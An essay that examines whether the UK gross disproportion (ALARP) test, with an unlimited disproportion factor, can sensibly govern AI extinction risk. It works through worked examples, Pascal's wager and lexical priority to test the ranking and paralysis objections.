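# Unlimited Disproportion Factors for Extinction Risk: the Fanaticism and Paralysis Objections

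## The gross disproportion test and what an extinction risk does to it

British health and safety law uses the gross disproportion test to decide how much an employer must do about a risk. The employer must adopt a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Engineers call the level of risk that remains "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test deliberately favours safety, so a safeguard that costs somewhat more than it is worth is still compulsory. Regulators express this margin as a disproportion factor, the multiple of a safeguard's benefit that its cost must exceed before the employer may refuse it.

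Courts and regulators developed the gross disproportion test for mines, chemical plants and pipelines, where an accident may kill many people but leaves nearly everyone else alive. Researchers now ask what the test would require of companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, which some of them fear might cause human extinction. The argument for an unlimited disproportion factor is that the bias towards safety should grow with the danger, and no danger is greater than extinction, so no cost is disproportionate. The three objections are that an unlimited factor may make it impossible to rank one safeguard above another, may require every precaution anyone can think of, and may let whoever describes the largest catastrophe control the decision.

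For AI, the test is still mostly a proposal. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) mentions ALARP as one of several criteria for acceptable risk, alongside the use of the best available technology and the consent of the people affected. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers of the most capable systems usually rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. The argument over an unlimited factor is therefore about what the test would require if a regulator or company seriously applied it to extinction.

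### The test as a computation

The gross disproportion test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a timberman employed by the Board who was killed when the side of an underground roadway fell on him. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure, and an owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to make them secure. The defect in this roadway was hidden, but according to CASCAIDr's case note *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the Board lost because its officials had never considered whether artificial support was practicable there, although more than half of the roads already had it.

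Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", which the officials had not done. The owner may leave the risk alone only by showing that the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker held in the same case that the greater the risk, the less weight the cost should carry. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), quotes both judges in the principles it gives its inspectors. HSE infers from Tucker's remark that the bias towards safety should itself increase with the risk, but admits that no authoritative case law considers the point.

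The presumption therefore favours the safeguard, and the employer has to rebut that presumption. In HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, spending £1m to spare five employees bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending £1m to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. For cases in between, HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* divides the cost of the safeguard by its benefit. If the result exceeds the disproportion factor, the duty holder (the employer or operator responsible for the risk) may treat the safeguard as not worth doing.

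Let C be the cost of the safeguard and D the disproportion factor. Let Δp be the risk reduction, the amount by which the safeguard lowers the probability of the catastrophe, and L the valuation of the loss, the money value put on the catastrophe. The benefit is then Δp × L, and the duty holder must adopt the safeguard whenever

C ≤ D × Δp × L.

HSE gives the example of a chemical plant with a life of 25 years and a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. HSE's values for 2003 range from £1,336,800 for a death to £300 for a slight injury, which makes L about £37.1m. The chance of an explosion over the plant's life is 25 in 100,000, so the benefit of eliminating that risk is £9,283. With a factor of 10, the company might reasonably have to spend about £93,000, and it could refuse a safeguard that cost more.

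D has a lower limit of 1. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide for British pipeline operators, points out that anything less would be a bias against safety. HSE offers no algorithm for setting D above 1 and leaves it to case-by-case judgement, though the figures regulators use in practice are modest. HSE holds that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one person each, which is a reason for D to rise with the size of a disaster. If the same reasoning applies to eight billion deaths, and no formula caps D, an unlimited factor begins to look like a plain extension of existing practice.

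But the requirement of reasonable practicability exists to limit what the law asks of operators. An operator could spend endlessly trying to bring a risk to zero, and UKOPA says that "economic activity would cease" if the law set no limit. A disproportion factor that justifies any cost removes that limit, even if the law still uses the term "reasonably practicable".

The requirement that disproportion be "gross" is also less secure in law than the regulator's guidance suggests. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a case about factory workers' hearing, the Court of Appeal had said that there must be "at least a substantial disproportion" before an employer could leave out a precaution. In the UK Supreme Court, Lord Mance called this "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". He also recalled an earlier mining case in which Lord Keith declined to measure an employer's liability solely by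 the proportion between risk and sacrifice. O'Leary, in *Factory fit*, reads the three majority judges as holding that the disproportion need not be gross, and the two dissenters as insisting that it must. HSE still teaches its inspectors the stricter test. The inequality is best taken as the regulator's model of the duty, and a court might well settle on a factor closer to 1. That would matter a lot for a chemical plant, but much less for a loss that someone values at infinity, because a factor of 1 already requires every precaution against such a loss, whatever it costs.

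### When the loss looks infinite

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) apply the test to extinction risk. They discuss safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. They think AI developers have adopted the term without enough of the engineering practice behind it. That practice includes assessing risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity. But if there were "even a negligible chance" that releasing a model would cause existential catastrophe, they write, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They say ALARP eases this difficulty because whoever owns the risk may decide that reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement gained, and release the system anyway.

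That remedy fails if the infinity stays in the calculation. Take L as infinite and consider any safeguard that lowers the probability of catastrophe at all. Its benefit is Δp × L, and a positive number times infinity is infinity, whether Δp is one in a hundred or one in a trillion. Now divide the cost by the benefit. Any finite sum divided by infinity is zero:

C ÷ (Δp × ∞) = 0 < 1 ≤ D.

The duty holder may refuse a safeguard only when the ratio of cost to improvement exceeds D, which is at least 1. When the improvement is infinite, the ratio is zero, so the duty holder can never judge the cost "grossly disproportionate to the improvement gained" and may never refuse.

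UKOPA's alternative method does not avoid the problem. It divides the annual cost of a measure by the fall in expected casualties, which is the expected number before the measure minus the expected number after it. If the loss is infinite and any chance of catastrophe remains after the measure, both numbers are infinite and their difference is undefined. The operator therefore cannot use this calculation to show disproportion either.

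More charitably, "would appear to be infinite" may mean only that the harm is too large for the usual scales. In that case ALARP does help, because a very large finite benefit can still be small compared with an even larger cost. But someone must first replace the infinity with a number, and Feakins and colleagues suggest none. Their call for "rigorous, context-specific risk assessment" is sensible advice about estimating Δp, but it doesn't help to set a value for L.

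A case where ALARP does work for machine learning shows how much depends on L being finite. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) asked when an engineering firm should let an image classifier inspect X-ray pictures of welds. Human inspection cost £350 a picture, and they assumed it was perfect. A missed defect could lead to a failure, which they estimated would cost from tens of thousands of pounds for a leak to several hundred thousand for a rupture. They estimated the classifier's error rates from 246 test pictures and compared three policies: human inspection throughout, full automation, and a hybrid that sent only the more worrying pictures to an inspector. The hybrid became the best choice when the share of sound welds passed 82.4% if every defect was mere porosity, or 87.2% if every defect was a crack.

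If the cost of failure in the same model is infinite, these crossing points vanish. The statistical method never assigns an error zero probability, so the automated and hybrid policies would both have an infinite expected loss, and human inspection would be preferred whether it cost £350 or £350m a picture. ALARP is useful because it is sensitive to price and evidence, and that sensitivity requires the worst outcome to have a finite value.

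### What exactly has no limit

The phrase "unlimited factor" covers at least three claims, which put the missing limit in different places in the inequality.

Lexical priority makes D infinite for any safeguard against extinction, keeps it finite for everything else, and leaves L finite throughout. Any reduction in extinction risk then outweighs any amount of other goods, which serve only to break ties. The name comes from dictionaries, where the second letter of a word affects its position only if the first letters agree. This ordering sharply separates extinction from disasters that fall just short of it. Suppose a safeguard cuts the probability of a disaster that would kill 7.9 billion people and leave 100 million survivors by one in a thousand. At £2m a life, its benefit is £15.8 trillion. Under lexical priority it still ranks below a safeguard that cuts the probability of extinction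 by one in a quadrillion, whose benefit at the same rate is £16.

A growing factor is finite for any given loss but rises without bound as losses increase. This version is closest to HSE's reasoning about large accidents, and it avoids the jump. Suppose, for illustration, that D were one hundredth of the number of deaths, with a minimum of 1. An accident that killed 1,000 people would have a factor of 10, and the extinction of 8 billion people would have a factor of 80 million. Because L also rises with the number of deaths, doubling the death toll of a large disaster would quadruple what the duty holder must spend to prevent it. But some costs would still be excessive at any given death toll.

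HSE, however, ties the factor to the size of the risk, which includes both how often the harm is likely to occur and how bad it would be. A factor that grows with severity alone ignores likelihood. This makes little difference for a disaster that is both terrible and fairly likely, but it decides the outcome for one that is terrible and almost certain not to happen, since under HSE's wording such a risk might warrant hardly any bias.

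An unbounded valuation keeps D fixed, at 10 or even at 1, but sets no upper limit on L. Every outcome can have a finite L, as long as a worse outcome with a higher L is always possible, for example because the loss includes future generations and nobody can say how many there would have been. Required spending is D × Δp × L, so a large enough L will justify any given cost, however small Δp is. The infinite severity in Feakins and colleagues' passage is the extreme case, in which L itself is infinite.

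The growing factor is less independent of the other options than it looks. If losses have a ceiling, a factor that rises with them is large but limited, unless it is designed to go to infinity as the toll approaches the whole of humanity, which is lexical priority with a smoother approach. If losses have no ceiling, a fixed factor of 1 is already enough to justify any cost, and the growth of D only reduces the loss needed to justify it. So the serious choice is between an infinite weight on extinction and an unlimited scale of losses.

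Lexical priority and an unbounded valuation with a fixed factor both lead to what decision theorists call fanaticism, the thesis that a risk of any probability, however small, can outweigh any finite cost if the stakes are large enough. With a fixed factor, the stakes must grow as the probability falls. Under lexical priority, the extinction of the people now alive outweighs any finite cost at every probability above zero.

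### Four safeguards

A hypothetical AI company illustrates the differences. It is considering four safeguards, each of which would slightly lower the probability of human extinction. The figures are made up for easy arithmetic.

The valuation of the loss is 8 billion lives at £2m each:

L = 8 × 10⁹ × £2 × 10⁶ = £1.6 × 10¹⁶,

or £16,000 trillion. The £2m is an ordinary sort of figure. It lies between the value HSE used for 2003 and the £2.5m or so that UKOPA gives at 2025 prices, and moving to the higher one would lower every ratio below by a fifth. The sum counts only people now alive.

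The company puts the probability of one recognised pathway to extinction at 1 in 1,000. Its first three measures address that pathway. Measure 1 strengthens the protection of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system, against theft. Measure 2 lengthens testing before release, and measure 3 withdraws a whole product line. Measure 4 would eliminate a remote pathway, meaning a route to extinction that someone can describe but for which there is almost no evidence. The company gives this pathway a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a quadrillion.

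| Measure | Cost (C) | Risk reduction (Δp) | Benefit (Δp × L) | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stronger protection of model weights | £40m | 10⁻⁸ | £160m | 0.25 |
| 2. Longer testing before release | £800m | 10⁻⁸ | £160m | 5 |
| 3. Withdrawal of a product line | £32bn | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | £320m | 100 |
| 4. Removal of a remote pathway | £1bn | 10⁻¹⁵ | £16 | 62.5 million |

Costs and probabilities cover the same period, so the example needs no discounting. Following HSE's conventions, the company compares each measure with its present situation and counts only the costs it would bear itself. The £32bn for measure 3 therefore excludes any loss to customers from no longer having the product.

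Nobody could know these probabilities so exactly. Koessler and colleagues call estimates of risk from AI "still highly unreliable", and even for industrial plant HSE warns that inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. A tenfold error in Δp would change measure 2's ratio from 5 to either 0.5, where the measure is clearly worth its cost, or 50, where that is doubtful. The verdict on measure 4 is less sensitive to error, because its ratio would still be 6,250 if the true probability of the remote pathway were ten thousand times higher than the company believes.

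Each figure in the last column is also the smallest value of D at which the company must adopt the measure. When D is 1, the test is a plain comparison of costs and benefits, and the company must adopt only measure 1. It must also adopt measure 2 once D reaches 5, measure 3 at 100, and measure 4 at 62.5 million.

With D infinite, the company must adopt all four measures, for £33.84bn. That includes paying £1bn for a benefit it values at £16. It cannot object that it lacks the money, because HSE does not accept a duty holder's ability to afford a measure as a legitimate part of the assessment. The first three measures, which cost £32.84bn, reduce the probability of the recognised pathway only from 0.001 to 0.00099996. Almost all of the original risk remains, and the company would also have to adopt any further safeguard that reduced it, however slightly and whatever the cost.

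The illustrative growing factor of 80 million still requires the company to take the same four measures, but measure 4 only narrowly qualifies. If measure 4 cost £2bn instead of £1bn, its ratio would be 125 million and the company could refuse it.

With D fixed at 10 and L as it stands, the company must adopt measures 1 and 2, for £840m, and may refuse the others. A larger L could change this. Measure 3 becomes compulsory if L is ten times as large. For measure 4, L would have to reach £10²³, the equivalent of 50 million billion lives at £2m each, or more than six million times the present population of the world. Someone might argue for such a number by counting distant generations, or might simply assert it, as in a Pascal's mugging, where a person gets someone to give something up by describing stakes so vast that they outweigh the implausibility of the claim.

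## Whether safeguards can still be ranked when any cost is justified

With an infinite factor the company must adopt all four measures, but it probably can't start them all at once, and if two of them need the same engineers it has to choose which to start first. HSE values cost-benefit analysis partly because it helps people choose between ways of reducing a risk. According to the ranking objection, an unlimited factor removes that help, because a safeguard that halves the risk of extinction scores no better than one that barely reduces it.

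### The argument from infinite arithmetic

The objection applies most directly to anyone who treats the harm of extinction as infinite. Feakins and colleagues wrote only that the severity would appear infinite, but Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that it is. They measure harm by the duration of the destruction as well as its extent. Because extinction lasts forever, they conclude that its total harm is infinite and that no finite gain can balance even a small probability of it.

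The ranking objection starts from that valuation and adds three premises:

1. L is infinite.
2. Any positive number times infinity is infinity, so every safeguard with a positive Δp has an infinite benefit.
3. All infinite benefits are equal.
4. One safeguard ranks above another only if its benefit minus its cost is greater.

Subtracting a finite cost from infinity leaves infinity, so no safeguard ranks above any other. Measure 3 reduces the probability of extinction by 20 million times as much as measure 4, yet

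2 × 10⁻⁸ × ∞ − £32bn = ∞ = 10⁻¹⁵ × ∞ − £1bn.

The second and third premises are standard rules for the extended real numbers, which are the ordinary number line with ∞ and −∞ added. These rules discard information that Taleb and colleagues consider important, which is that small risks of ruin accumulate, so a gambler who keeps taking them is eventually certain to be ruined. If someone runs a 1 in 10,000 risk 10,000 times, the probability of ruin is about 63%. A safeguard that halved the risk each time would reduce this to about 39%. But if ruin is an infinite loss, the expected loss is infinite at either probability, so the safeguard appears to achieve nothing.

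Treating extinction as an infinite loss does identify the best option when one option carries no risk, because that option's expected loss is finite and the expected loss of any risky option is infinite. Taleb and colleagues have this case in mind when they recommend changing the available options until none of them can lead to ruin. The company has no risk-free option, since the probability of the recognised pathway is still almost 1 in 1,000 after all four measures.

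The same difficulty arises in conservation, where some hoped that giving nature infinite value would stop governments from trading it for money. Colyvan, Justus and Regan (2010) argue in *The natural environment is valuable but not infinitely valuable* that this would cripple conservation. A manager who gives mangrove forest infinite value has no reason to save a large stretch rather than a small one, or to prefer a plan that will probably work to one that probably won't. The first failure, which concerns severity, also applies to extinction, because anyone who treats the loss of humanity as infinitely bad cannot count the loss of all life on Earth as worse.

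### Why a coin toss scores as well as the safeguard

Philosophers know the problem best from Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that belief in God might win an infinite reward, so that even a small probability of God's existence makes belief worth more than any worldly gain. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, grants Pascal all his premises and shows that the conclusion still doesn't follow. Suppose someone tosses a coin and takes up belief only if it lands heads. The expected value is

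½ × ∞ + ½ × (something finite) = ∞,

which is exactly what outright belief offers. A lottery ticket would do as well as the coin. Hájek calls such plans mixed strategies, and he argues that almost anything a person does is one, because there is always some chance of ending up a believer anyway.

Similarly, instead of paying £40m for measure 1 to protect its model weights, the company could hold a draw with a one-in-a-million chance of adopting the measure. The expected cost is £40 and the expected benefit is still infinite. If the company settles ties by price, it will prefer the draw to the safeguard, so an assumption meant to justify unlimited spending can lead it to spend almost nothing. Even a flat refusal has an infinite expected benefit, provided there is some chance that a later board will reverse it. For Hájek, a calculation that makes every action equally good refutes either decision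 theory or this use of infinity within it.

The draw would be no defence under the gross disproportion test, because measure 1 itself still satisfies the inequality. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance for inspectors of hazardous installations, requires the duty holder to implement every reasonably practicable option or combination of options, so the company cannot escape its duty by gambling. However, the company no longer has any indication of which duty matters most. The same guidance forbids inspectors to accept a less protective option merely because it is much cheaper, but when every benefit is infinite, inspectors cannot use the benefits to tell which option protects less.

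### Restoring the order

When several options have the same infinite expected value, an obvious way to rank them is by probability. George Schlesinger proposed that a rational person should choose the option most likely to win the prize. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, report a similar argument by Jackson and Rogers, who plausibly hold that a 0.9 chance of an infinite good is clearly better than a 0.1 chance.

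It is harder to justify using the probabilities only as a tie-breaker, after the multiplication has failed. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, explains that the case for maximising expected value rests on a theorem. If a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, some scale of value exists on which that person always prefers the option with the highest expected value. Infinite values break three of those axioms. One is the principle that a better chance of the better prize is preferable, which Schlesinger had to add back as a separate rule. Another is continuity, which requires that if one outcome lies between two others, some gamble on the outer two is exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose the three outcomes are losing nothing, losing £1 and extinction. If extinction is infinitely bad, a gamble with any positive probability of it is worse than losing £1, and one with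 zero probability is better, so no gamble is exactly as good. Multiplying Δp by an infinite L therefore applies a rule whose justification assumes that L is finite.

Other number systems avoid the collapse. John Conway's surreal numbers include an infinite number ω that obeys ordinary arithmetic, so half of ω is smaller than ω. If L is ω, measure 3 is worth 2 × 10⁻⁸ω, measures 1 and 2 are worth 10⁻⁸ω each, and measure 4 is worth 10⁻¹⁵ω. Each benefit exceeds any finite cost, but the benefits are no longer all equal.

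Lexical priority achieves this without any infinite arithmetic. The company writes each safeguard as an ordered pair, with the risk reduction first and the cost second. It compares the first entries, and looks at the second only if the first are equal:

- Measure 3: (2 × 10⁻⁸, £32bn)
- Measure 1: (10⁻⁸, £40m)
- Measure 2: (10⁻⁸, £800m)
- Measure 4: (10⁻¹⁵, £1bn)

Measure 3 ranks first, followed by measures 1 and 2, which tie on risk and are ordered by cost, and then measure 4. Tossing a coin to decide whether to adopt measure 3 has a first entry of 10⁻⁸, so it ranks below adopting measure 3 outright. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* proposes such utilities for catastrophic environmental harm, which suggests that they have a use beyond defending Pascal's Wager.

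The two methods differ on infinitesimal probabilities, which are above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive fraction. In Conway's system, a safeguard against a pathway with probability 1/ω has a finite benefit, because 1/ω times ω is 1, so the company might refuse it. Under lexical priority, even an infinitesimal reduction in extinction risk outranks every other good.

Hájek thinks repairs like these fail Pascal, whose theology required salvation to be the best thing possible. Since ω + 1 is greater than ω, salvation would no longer be the best. This matters much less for extinction, because people who fear it don't have to believe it is the worst thing possible. But defenders of lexical priority do face a related worry, because they need a reason to stop at two levels of value. Someone could add a third by placing the extinction of all life above human extinction, and human extinction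 would then only break ties.

### Risk reduction per pound

Ranking by Δp alone is a poor guide when money is limited. It puts measure 3 first, at £32bn, although measures 1 and 2 together achieve the same reduction for £840m. The company would do better to rank by risk reduction per pound.

| Measure | Δp | Δp per pound | Cost per expected life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stronger protection of model weights | 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | £500,000 |
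| 2. Longer testing before release | 10⁻⁸ | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁷ | £10m |
| 3. Withdrawal of a product line | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁹ | £200m |
| 4. Removal of a remote pathway | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻²⁴ | £125 trillion |

The order is now 1, 2, 3, 4. A believer in lexical priority can accept it, because buying the cheapest reductions first usually removes the most risk for a fixed budget. This can fail when measures are large and indivisible. With £32.04bn, the company could afford measures 1 and 3, for a total reduction of 3 × 10⁻⁸. If it worked down the list instead, it would buy measures 1 and 2, be unable to afford measure 3, and end up with measure 4 and a total of barely more than 2 × 10⁻⁸. It therefore has to compare combinations as well as single measures.

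The last column uses HSE's method of dividing a measure's cost by the number of deaths it prevents. With 8 billion lives at stake, measure 1 saves 80 lives in expectation, at £500,000 each. Because all four measures guard against the same loss, this column ranks them in the same order as the one beside it, and neither column depends on the value placed on a life.

The company needs the value of preventing a death only to decide where to stop. Dividing the cost per death prevented by that value gives the ratio of cost to benefit again. HSE's inspectors compare this ratio with a factor of at least 1, and possibly 2, for risks that are nearly negligible, rising to at least 10 for those that are almost intolerable. At £2m a life and a factor of 10, the company may stop once a measure costs more than £20m per expected life saved, which happens between measures 2 and 3. Without a limit on the factor,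 the list keeps its order but loses the stopping point that the gross disproportion test is meant to provide, so it continues past measure 4 to every safeguard with a positive Δp.

A budget would end the list somewhere, but only by bringing back affordability, which HSE excludes from the assessment.

### Differences too small to estimate

Under lexical priority, measure 4 ranks last of the four safeguards but still comes before anything else the company might do with the money. If the £1bn could instead save 500 people through ordinary workplace safety, at £2m each, the company would still have to choose measure 4, which saves 0.000008 of a life in expectation.

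Colyvan and colleagues object to lexical orderings on these grounds, saying that trade-offs between all outcomes must be possible, which is the continuity axiom again. A defender can answer that lexical orderings are meant to rule out trading extinction against lesser goods. But no safeguard offers certainty, so the rule has to cover probabilities as well as outcomes. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, warns that under risk such theories may become irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. If priority applied only to certain extinction, it would never affect the company's choices, and if it applied at every probability, the company would have to adopt measure 4.

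In practice, cost would hardly ever affect the ranking, because real estimates of Δp would hardly ever tie exactly. Measures 1 and 2 tie in the example only because both have the same round figure for Δp. Suppose a new estimate puts measure 2 at 1.0000001 × 10⁻⁸. It now ranks above measure 1 because of a difference of 10⁻¹⁵, even though it costs twenty times as much. If the company could adopt only one of them, it would have to pay an extra £760m for that difference. HSE warns its inspectors that estimated accident frequencies may be out by a factor of ten or more, so the ranking would depend on digits that nobody can measure.

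Ranking safeguards by risk reduction per pound is less sensitive to errors in the estimates. Measure 1 buys twenty times as much risk reduction per pound as measure 2, and measure 2 twenty times as much as measure 3, so a tenfold error in a single estimate would not reverse either pair, though tenfold errors in opposite directions could. But this ranking applies only where safeguards compete for the same limited money. If the company can afford either of two versions of a safeguard and has no other way to spend the money on reducing extinction risk, then under lexical priority it must again compare them by Δp, however small the difference.

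### Which unlimited factors the objection defeats

The ranking objection works against an infinite valuation of the loss under the ordinary rules for ∞, but not against an infinite disproportion factor as such. If D is infinite and L is finite, there is no limit on what the company might have to spend on any measure, but it can still rank the measures by their ratios of cost to benefit, which are unchanged.

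A growing factor and an unbounded valuation are safer still, because D and L are both finite in any given case. Hájek shows that an argument like Pascal's can work without infinity. Only finitely many people will ever consider the wager, so a large enough finite reward would persuade all of those who give God's existence an ordinary positive probability. Similarly, a regulator who wanted all four measures while keeping the factor at 1 could set L at £10²⁴. Measure 1 would then be worth £10¹⁶, and a coin toss to decide whether to adopt it would be worth half as much, so the company could rank the measure above the coin toss. The expected loss may still be infinite, even though each possible loss is finite, if larger and larger losses are possible and their probabilities fall too slowly.

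## Whether an unlimited factor requires every conceivable measure

If the disproportion factor is infinite, a company can never stop adding safeguards, however well it ranks them. The paralysis objection is that nobody could obey such a rule. A lawyer may object that it removes the limit set by the words "reasonably practicable", and an economist that the measures together cost more than anyone has. A philosopher may object that many safeguards carry some risk of extinction themselves, so the rule forbids steps it also requires.

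### "Reasonably practicable" and "physically possible"

In *Edwards*, Lord Justice Asquith called "reasonably practicable" a narrower term than "physically possible". An employer may refuse a physically possible measure if it is grossly disproportionate. An infinite factor removes this ground for refusal, so "reasonably practicable" then covers every physically possible measure that lowers the probability of extinction at all.

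HSE's guide for new inspectors lists as a fallacy the idea that they can insist on all possible risk controls, "however theoretical". Inspectors must apply the gross disproportion test to each protective barrier, although the guide acknowledges the temptation to keep demanding more. If the disproportion factor were infinite, the law would allow inspectors to insist on every possible control for extinction risks.

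HSE does not expect duty holders to consider hazards that are not a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm, which might excuse the company from measure 4. But HSE adds that whether an employer must consider a foreseeable but unlikely event, such as an earthquake, depends on the consequences. Since extinction is about as bad as consequences get, the company would have to argue that the remote pathway is not reasonably foreseeable at all, even though someone has already described it.

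A supporter of the unlimited factor can reply that the legal objection only shows that extinction calls for a prohibition instead of the gross disproportion test. British practice already has something close to such a prohibition. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where a major chemical accident could happen, sorts risks to individuals into three bands. Risks in the highest band are intolerable. The operator cannot show that they are ALARP and must reduce them "almost irrespective of cost".

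This is a good reply, but a prohibition of this kind requires less than an unlimited factor. The bands depend on how likely a given person is to be killed. Extinction kills everyone, so the recognised pathway gives each person a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, which a regulator might well call intolerable. The chance from the remote pathway is one in a quadrillion, which would hardly count. A prohibition could therefore stop the company from running the large risk without making it spend £1bn on the tiny one.

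The gross disproportion test also does not easily produce a prohibition by itself. HSE may reject a design that leaves the risk too high, or prevent further work. But if the "very essence or ethos" of a business depends on the design, HSE says it could not reject the design to stop the business from going ahead, and could only ask how to make the design safer. HSE expects such cases to be rare, but a company that exists to build the most capable AI systems could plausibly claim that its business is one, so a ban would probably need its own legislation.

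### Measures have no natural end, but budgets do

Some safeguards can be extended indefinitely. Suppose the company can keep testing its system for £800m a month. The first month lowers the probability of extinction by 10⁻⁸, as measure 2 does, and each later month lowers it by half as much as the month before. The ratio of cost to benefit therefore starts at 5 and doubles each month. With a factor of 10, the company must test for two months. With the illustrative growing factor of 80 million, it must test for 24 months, at a total cost of £19.2bn. With an infinite factor, it must always test for another month and can never release the system, even though testing for ever would lower the probability by only 2 × 10⁻⁸ in total.

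A finite factor ends the series, but judging each measure separately can still be a mistake. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) ask which of several possible disasters a society should prevent. They measure the benefit of averting a disaster by willingness to pay, the largest share of consumption that society would permanently give up to avert it. They express the cost in the same terms, as a permanent tax on consumption. In their full model, disasters strike at random but at a known average rate, can recur, and destroy a random share of consumption each time.

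They introduce the idea with a simpler case. Two catastrophes will certainly strike at a known future date unless society averts them. Each would halve consumption, so both together would leave a quarter of it. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, both today and at the later date. Welfare at each date is −1 divided by consumption, so losing a given amount hurts poor people more than rich people.

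| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Averting either catastrophe would cost 35% of society's consumption. Society would pay up to 40% to avert one while the other still threatened, so averting each looks worthwhile. But the best choice is to avert only one, because society would then pay only 33% of its remaining consumption to avert the other. It would pay more while both threatened because a second catastrophe could make people poorer, which makes any consumption they can save more valuable.

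Choosing the most worthwhile project first can lead to the wrong set of projects. Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three catastrophes, where the benefit of averting the first far exceeds the cost and the benefit of averting each of the others exceeds it only somewhat. If society could avert only one, it should avert the first. If it can avert any combination, the best plan is to avert the second and third and leave the first.

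Ordinary cost-benefit analysis still works when projects are small compared with the economy and there are not too many of them. The company's four measures meet these conditions, but a list of every conceivable safeguard does not. In an earlier version of the paper, Martin and Pindyck (2014) imagine a great many independent catastrophes, all equally costly and equally beneficial to avert. Under cost-benefit analysis, either all of them or none would be worth averting, and averting all of them would reduce consumption almost to zero. If each cost 5% of consumption to avert, a society that averted 100 would have about 0.6% of its consumption left.

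This argument counts less clearly against an unlimited factor for extinction, because the catastrophes in the simple case are survivable. With the same measure of welfare and only one catastrophe, society would give up 33% of its consumption to prevent the loss of half, 82% to prevent the loss of nine-tenths and 98% to prevent the loss of 99%. If extinction counts as zero consumption, the welfare it yields is minus infinity, and society should give up any share of its consumption less than 100% to remove even a small chance of extinction. According to a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the standard tools of economics suit marginal changes and familiar outcomes, and extinction is neither marginal nor familiar.

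So a believer in lexical priority can accept the economics. The duty would be to spend everything available on whatever combination of measures reduces extinction risk most, but not to spend money that does not exist. This duty is extraordinarily demanding, but it is possible to obey. It fails as a reading of British law, because HSE does not accept inability to pay as an excuse. There is also a practical reason to stop before spending everything. A society that had given up nearly all its consumption might struggle to keep its laboratories, governments and power stations running, which could make it more likely to die out.

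### When a safeguard carries its own risk of extinction

The philosopher Neil Manson used this difficulty to argue against what he called the catastrophe principle. It says that if an activity might have a catastrophic effect, society should impose a remedy, however weak the evidence for the danger. His argument follows the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager. Pascal considered only one God, but there might instead be a jealous god who punishes people for believing in Pascal's God. If that possibility also has infinite stakes, the wager no longer favours belief.

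Remedies for catastrophe have the same problem. *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall 2017) retells Manson's example, in which cutting greenhouse gas emissions might cause a worldwide depression that brings militarist governments to power and ends in nuclear war. The story is far-fetched, but the catastrophe principle requires only that a disaster be possible. Manson concluded, in a passage quoted in the student essay *Final paper for PHIL321*, that a catastrophic threat does not oblige us to adopt a remedy unless we also know that the remedy will not lead to catastrophe. Nobody could know that about a large intervention if it meant ruling out every possible way the intervention could end in disaster.

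Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues more broadly against strong versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against possible harms before they have proof. Regulation always creates its own risks, so a principle that forbids all risky steps also forbids regulation. In *Precautions & nature* he writes that "the principle bans what it simultaneously mandates" and therefore prohibits regulation, inaction "and every step in between".

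Clarke (2005), in *Future Technologies, Dystopic Futures and the Precautionary Principle*, applies both arguments to proposals to halt or restrict research on artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and genetic engineering on the grounds that it might end in catastrophe. He finds that versions of the precautionary principle strong enough to justify such restrictions give contradictory advice. Weaker versions avoid the contradiction but do not appear strong enough to justify the restrictions.

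The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports two replies to Sunstein from Alan Randall. He argues that most precautionary principles apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. In the historical cases that defenders of precaution cite, such as asbestos, waiting for proof mostly did more harm than acting early would have.

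Randall's first reply has little force when applied to an unlimited factor for extinction. The factor already applies only to the most severe danger, and Manson's example shows that measures against one route to extinction can create another. The second reply is better, but it depends on comparing the sizes of the two risks, which a rule requiring action against every risk above zero does not do.

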